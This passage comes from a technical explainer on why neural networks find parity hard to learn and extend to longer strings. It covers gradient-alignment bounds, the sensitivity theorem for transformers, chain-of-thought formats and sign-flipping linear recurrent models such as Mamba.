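Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew during the plateau and distinguished learning from training on pure noise.

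The theory gives little reason to think that an LSTM stuck at a loss of 0.693 on 50-bit strings is making hidden progress. A Fourier gap separates relevant bits from irrelevant ones, and full parity has no irrelevant bits. The experiments stopped at $k = 4$, and putting $n = k = 50$ into $n^{k-1}$ gives about $10^{83}$ steps. The formula is meant for small $k$, so that number isn't a prediction, but it gives little reason to continue training. A simple check is to train a second copy of the LSTM on coin-flip labels. If the weights of both copies move in much the same way, there is probably no hidden progress.

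### Full parity and the starting weights

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn full parity efficiently if its first-layer weights start at random values of +1 or −1. With Gaussian starting weights, the same kind of network does no better than chance unless it has exponentially many units or trains for exponentially many steps.

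The reason can be seen in the weighted sum that enters a hidden unit. If all the weights are +1 or −1, this sum has only $d+1$ possible values, and the parity alternates from each value to the next. When a unit responds only to sums above some threshold, the odd and even strings above it mostly cancel, but not completely. For example, a majority vote over five bits has a correlation of 3/8 with the parity of all five, as large as its correlation with any single bit. With 51 bits, the correlation with parity still has a magnitude of about 0.11. The output layer can combine many such weak signals. In the proof, a single full gradient step on the output weights is enough, given on the order of $d^4$ ReLU units.

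With Gaussian weights, almost every string produces a different sum. Odd and even strings are mixed across the whole range of sums, so their contributions to the correlation nearly cancel, leaving a correlation that is exponentially small in $d$.

To turn this into a proof of failure, Abbe and colleagues define the gradient alignment of a network with target $f$ as

$$\mathrm{GAL}_f = \mathbb{E}_\theta \big\| \Gamma_f(\theta) - \Gamma_r(\theta) \big\|^2 ,$$

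where $\theta$ stands for the random starting weights, $\Gamma_f$ is the average gradient with the true labels, and $\Gamma_r$ is the average gradient with coin-flip labels. If the alignment is tiny, training on parity moves the weights almost exactly as training on coin flips would. A little noise in each step then makes the two runs practically indistinguishable, so the network can't have learned parity.

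More precisely, suppose the alignment is at most $\varepsilon$ at the start and stays that small under the random drift that the noise alone could cause. After $T$ steps with noise of size $\tau$, accuracy is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{T\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2\tau}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-24}$, a million steps and $\tau = 0.001$, that is 50.05%.

Nobody fully understands the range between these two kinds of starting weights. Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights and proved that learning survives noise of up to order $1/d$ but fails above some constant level. In experiments, a network with three hidden layers still learned something on 50-bit strings with noise of 0.1 or 0.2, but not on longer strings. Starting weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 failed, as did ±1 weights with some set to zero, so the success of ±1 weights looks like a special case.

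These results carry over only partly to an LSTM. Common software starts LSTMs from continuous random weights, which resemble the Gaussian case more than the ±1 case. The accuracy bound applies to any network with a linear output layer, including one that reuses its weights at every step, as an LSTM does. However, Abbe and colleagues' proof that the alignment is tiny covers only two-layer ReLU networks. They also proved the bound only for the correlation loss $-y\hat y$ and left hinge loss open, whereas OpenAI's exercise would normally use cross-entropy.

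The toy calculation suggests that recurrence doesn't remove the problem. At $w = 0$, the gradient alignment is the square of the average gradient, about $2 \times 10^{-27}$ for 50 bits but 0.25 for one or two bits. An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so it can apply what it learned from short strings to long ones. A fully connected network lacks this advantage because it has separate weights for each position.

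Training might instead fail because it gets trapped in a bad local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse. Furman and colleagues studied this possibility in tree tensor networks, which can compute the parity of all $n$ bits by combining them in pairs up a tree. They proved that a local minimum is always a perfect solution if no smaller weights would give the same outputs. They also examined the point where the network gives odd and even equal scores for every string. Close to that point, moving the weights a distance $r$ can lower the loss by at most a constant times $r^{\,n/2+1}$. For 64 bits and $r = 0.1$, that is $10^{-33}$ times the constant.

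The loss can therefore always be reduced, but its surface is almost flat near that point. This fits the flat loss curves in the exercise better than a local minimum would. The comparison is loose because these networks have separate weights at every node of the tree, while an LSTM uses the same weights at every step.

### Labels for intermediate results

Running labels made the exercise easy for a two-unit LSTM, and theory supports the idea of training on intermediate results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. It splits the problem into a tree of small tasks, each the XOR of two earlier results, and places the intermediate results after the input as extra symbols for the network to predict. The network receives the correct earlier results as input during training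 (teacher forcing), but must use its own predictions at test time.

They proved that a plain recurrent network with ReLU units can learn the task this way in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits. The proof assumes that the network is very wide and that only its recurrent weights are trained. The computation required for training grows exponentially with the number of symbols that each answer depends on, which is always two with intermediate labels but half the input length without them.

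Mistakes can accumulate at test time, but the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps during training. If each of 50 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 5% of the time.

Wies and colleagues relied on the 2017 result about random parities for the case without intermediate labels. The exponential difference they proved therefore applies to finding an unknown subset of bits, and it doesn't show that a recurrent network must fail on full parity with only a final label. They also trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base on the 32-bit task. It learned easily with intermediate labels, but learned nothing in over two million steps without them.

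The exercise differs slightly from this setup, because the network has to predict the running labels but doesn't receive them as input. Experiments suggest that predicting them is enough for the network to learn parity on short strings. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), one-layer recurrent networks with fewer than 20 hidden units learned to output the running parity of 20-step sequences, for five independent bit streams at once.

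Later proofs extend the result to simplified transformers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that with teacher forcing, one gradient update can be enough to learn the parity of an unknown subset. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) begin training with all the intermediate results and remove one level of the tree at a time. After $\log_2 k$ stages, the network gives the answer directly. Intermediate results can thus be necessary for learning a parity even when the trained network doesn't have to write them out.

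Step-by-step labels don't remove every difficulty. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), a one-layer transformer trained on full parity with these labels still ran into vanishing gradients and needed an extra loss term from an easier task to start learning.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) comes closer to OpenAI's mixed-length training. A transformer learns the parity of the first $k$ bits, then receives its own internal result as an extra input while it learns the parity of the first $k+1$, so each stage adds only one XOR. The method presents the lengths in order, unlike OpenAI's dataset, and its theoretical analysis assumes the network learns each stage perfectly before the next begins.

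## Can transformers learn parity and extend it to longer strings?

Transformers can learn to compute the parity of short strings, but their accuracy usually falls to about 50% on strings longer than those in training. Having them write out intermediate steps can fix this, but only if the format is suitable.

An LSTM reads one bit at a time, so a longer string gets more steps of computation. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, takes in all the bits at once. It passes them through a fixed number of layers, so a 500-bit string gets no more layers than a 5-bit one. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

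### What a transformer can represent

If attention weights all the bits equally, their average is the fraction of ones, and the feed-forward network has to turn this fraction into a parity. With 50 bits, a fraction of 0.50 means 25 ones, which is odd, and 0.52 means 26 ones, which is even. The correct answer switches 50 times as the fraction goes from 0 to 1. With 500 bits it switches 500 times, and a fraction of 0.50 means 250 ones, which is even. A network that has learned the right answer for each fraction at one length has therefore learned little about other lengths.

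In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that under two formal models of attention, no transformer can compute parity at every length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why this left the question open for real transformers. One of the 2020 proofs relies on the fact that flipping one of $n$ bits changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. Real transformers also use layer normalization, which divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation and can magnify a tiny difference. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this to build a transformer by hand that computes parity. Training did not find such a solution, and small changes to one of the hand-set weights raised the loss sharply.

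The $1/n$ limit also wrongly suggests that transformers should have difficulty reporting even the first bit of a string, which they learn to do well.

### The sensitivity theorem

Hahn and Rofin's explanation uses average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all inputs. For a function $f$ with outputs +1 and −1,

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \ne f(x)\,\},$$

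where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Parity has the highest possible value, $n$. For a majority vote the value grows like $\sqrt n$ and is about 6 for 50 bits. For the first bit it is 1 at every length.

They first prove that a sensitive function needs large weights or strong magnification:

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

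$C$ depends on the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, and Blowup measures how much layer normalization magnifies differences across all the layers. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$. It stays bounded for majority and the first bit, which is consistent with transformers learning both.

The main theorem concerns what happens to a finished solution $T_\theta$ when its weights $\theta$ change slightly. Let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in output on strings of length $n$ after the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. If the outputs are +1 and −1, then

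$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\; S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$, the width, is more than $12L$. The last term is tiny for a wide network, so for parity the bound is close to 1. A network that output 0 for every string would have the same squared error.

Any change in the weights, however small, typically makes the network fail on strings beyond some length. To compute parity, the network must strongly magnify the effect of each bit, and a small random change in the weights disrupts this enough to remove most of the sensitivity. Training on short strings can only bring the weights close to an exact solution, which is not enough for long strings.

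To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on one length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits. They measured the sharpness of each solution, meaning how much the output changed after small random changes to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and rose little for three other functions: majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to learn, so their results show that a transformer can learn parity at a fixed length but not how reliably it does so.

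The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular network will fail. It describes the loss around a solution, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent cannot reach it. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models are decoders, in which positions cannot attend to later ones.

### Tests on longer strings

Model size made little difference in a 2022 Google study, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 bits. All four were accurate at those lengths but failed on longer strings.

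A second experiment in that paper kept every string at 30 bits and varied the number of ones. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the models scored 100% on that range and did no better than guessing outside it. This suggests they had learned an answer for each count rather than the two-state automaton, which works for any number of ones.

More recent transformers have the same difficulty. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (May 2026), Pert, Alrajeh and Russo trained several architectures on strings of 1 to 40 bits, giving them only the final label for each string. They tested each model on 512 strings at each length from 41 to 500. The table gives the mean accuracy over three random starts.

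| Network | Accuracy on 41–500 bits |
|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 100.0% |
| LSTM | 100.0% |
| MLP-LDRU | 100.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.4% |
| Transformer with ALiBi | 49.9% |
| Transformer with randomized RoPE | 49.9% |

ALiBi and RoPE give a transformer information about the order of the bits. ALiBi reduces attention to distant positions, and RoPE takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. The randomized version draws position numbers from a wider range during training, to prepare the network for longer strings. Neither helped with parity. Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent model, a type covered at the end of this section.

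All three of Pert and colleagues' LSTMs succeeded, whereas Butoi and colleagues' LSTMs averaged only 66% accuracy when trained on the final label alone. This may be because Butoi and colleagues used a small training set, while Pert and colleagues trained for at least 100,000 steps.

MLP-LDRU, the network that Pert and colleagues propose, combines neighbouring bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, with the same weights in every round. A 500-bit string takes nine rounds. The network's success suggests that bits don't have to be read one by one, provided that the number of steps grows with the string's length and the steps share weights.

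Transformers can extend some other counting tasks to longer strings. In September 2026, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, compared three tasks on strings of a's and b's:

- are there more than $k$ a's?
- are there more than $k$ a's, and also more a's than b's?
- is the number of a's even and at most $2k$?

The last is a capped version of parity. They trained on strings of up to 50 letters for the smaller values of $k$ and up to 256 for $k = 64$. On strings two to three times as long as the training maximum, accuracy was at least 93.8% on the first task and 96.8% on the second for every $k$. On capped parity, accuracy was nearly perfect for $k = 2$ but fell to 84.2% for $k = 8$ and 74.2% for $k = 64$.

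Even 74.2% is weak evidence of any skill at parity. Half the test strings satisfied both conditions, and another quarter had an even number of a's but exceeded the cap. A network that checked only the cap would classify all of those correctly and score at least 75%.

Zetzsche and colleagues relate the difference to how compactly each rule can be written in C-RASP, a small formal language for counting and comparing. Writing "more than $k$" takes about as many symbols as $k$ has digits. A formula for capped parity has to list every allowed count ("0 or 2 or 4 …"), and they prove that its size must grow in proportion to $k$ in the two restricted versions of C-RASP they study. Their upper bound on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with the size of the formula. This is consistent with the poor results on parity, but an upper bound doesn't prove that parity needs that many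 strings.

### Writing out the running parity

With chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. For parity, these steps can be the running parity. To process 1011, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1 and gives the last value as its answer. The model runs again for every symbol it writes, so a longer string gets more computation, as in an LSTM.

Each step in writing out the running parity is a single XOR, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the string. The sensitivity theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a fragile solution. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to do this, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

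Kim and Suzuki's proof in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* covers only sparse parity. For full parity, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived bounds on the error with and without written steps. In simplified form, for strings of $T$ bits they are

$$\delta_{\text{steps}} \le 4T\,e^{A-B}, \qquad \delta_{\text{one pass}} \le 4\,e^{TA-B}.$$

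$B$ grows with the number of training examples. $A$ reflects the weights and sharpness of a hand-built transformer that computes the XOR of two bits. With written steps, the errors of the $T$ steps add up, so the bound grows roughly linearly with length, though $A$ also depends somewhat on $T$. In one pass, $T$ appears in the bound's exponent. If $A = 1$ and $B = 20$, the bound for 50 bits is about one in a million with written steps. In one pass it is $4 \times 10^{13}$, which is useless as a bound on an error rate.

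This comparison alone can't show that learning in one pass must fail, because the error can be small even when the upper bound on it is useless. The bounds also assume that the learner finds a solution that fits the training data perfectly, with weights no larger than those of the hand-built solution, and that is no sharper than it. Gradient descent may not find such a solution. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's experiments on functions made from sparse parities, they got small transformers to converge only on parities of up to five bits.

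Low sensitivity also doesn't ensure that the model can find the right bit at each step. In the 2022 Google experiments, models trained to write out their steps still failed on strings longer than any in training. Even their early steps were often wrong, which suggests that the models had not learned to locate the next bit in a long string. Adding padding so that the relevant positions matched those in training helped but did not solve the problem. Showing a large model a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, worked better.

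Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, designed a format that avoids looking up individual bits. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". To decide when to stop, the model only has to compare two counts, which transformers can do on strings of any length.

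The transformers had 25 million parameters and were trained from scratch on strings of up to 30 bits. Models trained with this format still worked at 60 bits, while models trained on a more ordinary chain of thought failed. The reported results come from the best three of seven random starts, chosen partly by their performance on longer strings, so they show that the format can work but not how often it does. They also cover only a doubling in length, far less than the LSTM's extension from 40 bits to 500.

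### A large language model without written steps

Large language models can fail on very short strings if they have to answer immediately. Sato (*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, January 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on every bit string in order of length, without written reasoning or external tools. The model was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits. At length five, it answered that 11000 has parity 1, although the string has two ones.

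Sato's measure is the largest size at which a model makes no mistakes, so a single error at length five sets the result to four. It doesn't measure average accuracy on longer strings. It also depends on the prompt. In Sato's multiplication tests, changing the wording moved one model's limit from 26 to 43. The parity result therefore describes one prompt and one model version, from December 2025. It doesn't measure what the model can do when it writes out its steps or when it can run a one-line program.

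### Linear recurrent models

OpenAI's 2018 list also included transformers with linear attention as a research problem. Linear attention simplifies the usual attention calculation so that a recurrent network can do it one step at a time. It is one of a family of linear recurrent models that also includes state-space models such as Mamba. These models keep a running state, as an LSTM does, but can process many steps of a sequence in parallel during training.

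That speed comes from a restriction on the update. In the simplest case, each number $h$ in the state follows

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the current input but not on the state. This is called a diagonal transition, because no number in the state affects another. The multipliers $a$ are the eigenvalues of the transition matrix.

Suppose $h$ should equal $E$ when the parity so far is even and $O$ when it is odd. Reading a 1 must swap the two values, so $aE + b = O$ and $aO + b = E$. Subtracting the equations gives $a(E - O) = -(E - O)$, so $a = -1$, which matches $w = -1$ in the earlier toy calculation. Grazzi and colleagues pointed out this requirement in their 2024 work on negative eigenvalues in linear recurrent networks. Standard Mamba has only positive multipliers, so it can shrink a state but cannot flip its sign.

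Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this with running labels in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. They trained models on gradually longer strings, up to 60 bits, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 bits. The table gives the greatest length at which the best configuration was still at least 90% accurate.

| Model | Transition | One layer | Two layers |
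|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | real, positive | failed in training | 60 |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | real, signed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mamba-3 | complex | 200 | 300 |
| Gated DeltaNet | matrix | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plain recurrent network (tanh) | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Mamba succeeded once its multipliers could be negative. Complex multipliers can also flip a sign, since a half turn in the complex plane is multiplication by −1, but Mamba-3, which uses them, lost accuracy at much shorter lengths than Mamba with negative multipliers.

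A model that can flip its state can still fail if errors build up. Chung and colleagues prove that a linear model that preserves its states exactly cannot correct errors in them. In the parity example, an error $\delta$ in the state becomes $-\delta$ after one flip and $\delta$ again after the next, so it never shrinks. The hand-built LSTM cell corrects such errors because each 1 overwrites the stored value along with its error.

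Uncorrected errors do fairly little harm in parity, because there are only two states and the answer stays right as long as the error is less than half the distance between them. But the multiplier must be very close to −1. A 1,000-bit string has about 500 ones, and after 500 flips a multiplier of −0.999 leaves 61% of the original distance between the states, while −0.99 leaves less than 1%. On a harder task, tracking the order of three objects as they swap places, the signed version of Mamba reached only 100 steps with one layer and 200 with two, while the plain recurrent network still reached 1,000.

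Gated DeltaNet reached 1,000 bits in Chung and colleagues' experiment but scored only 53.4% in Pert and colleagues' comparison. Chung and colleagues trained it with running labels on gradually longer strings, and reported the best result from a search over settings and random starts. Pert and colleagues gave it only the final label and averaged three runs. Because the setups differed, the two results don't contradict each other, and running labels may account for much of the gap.
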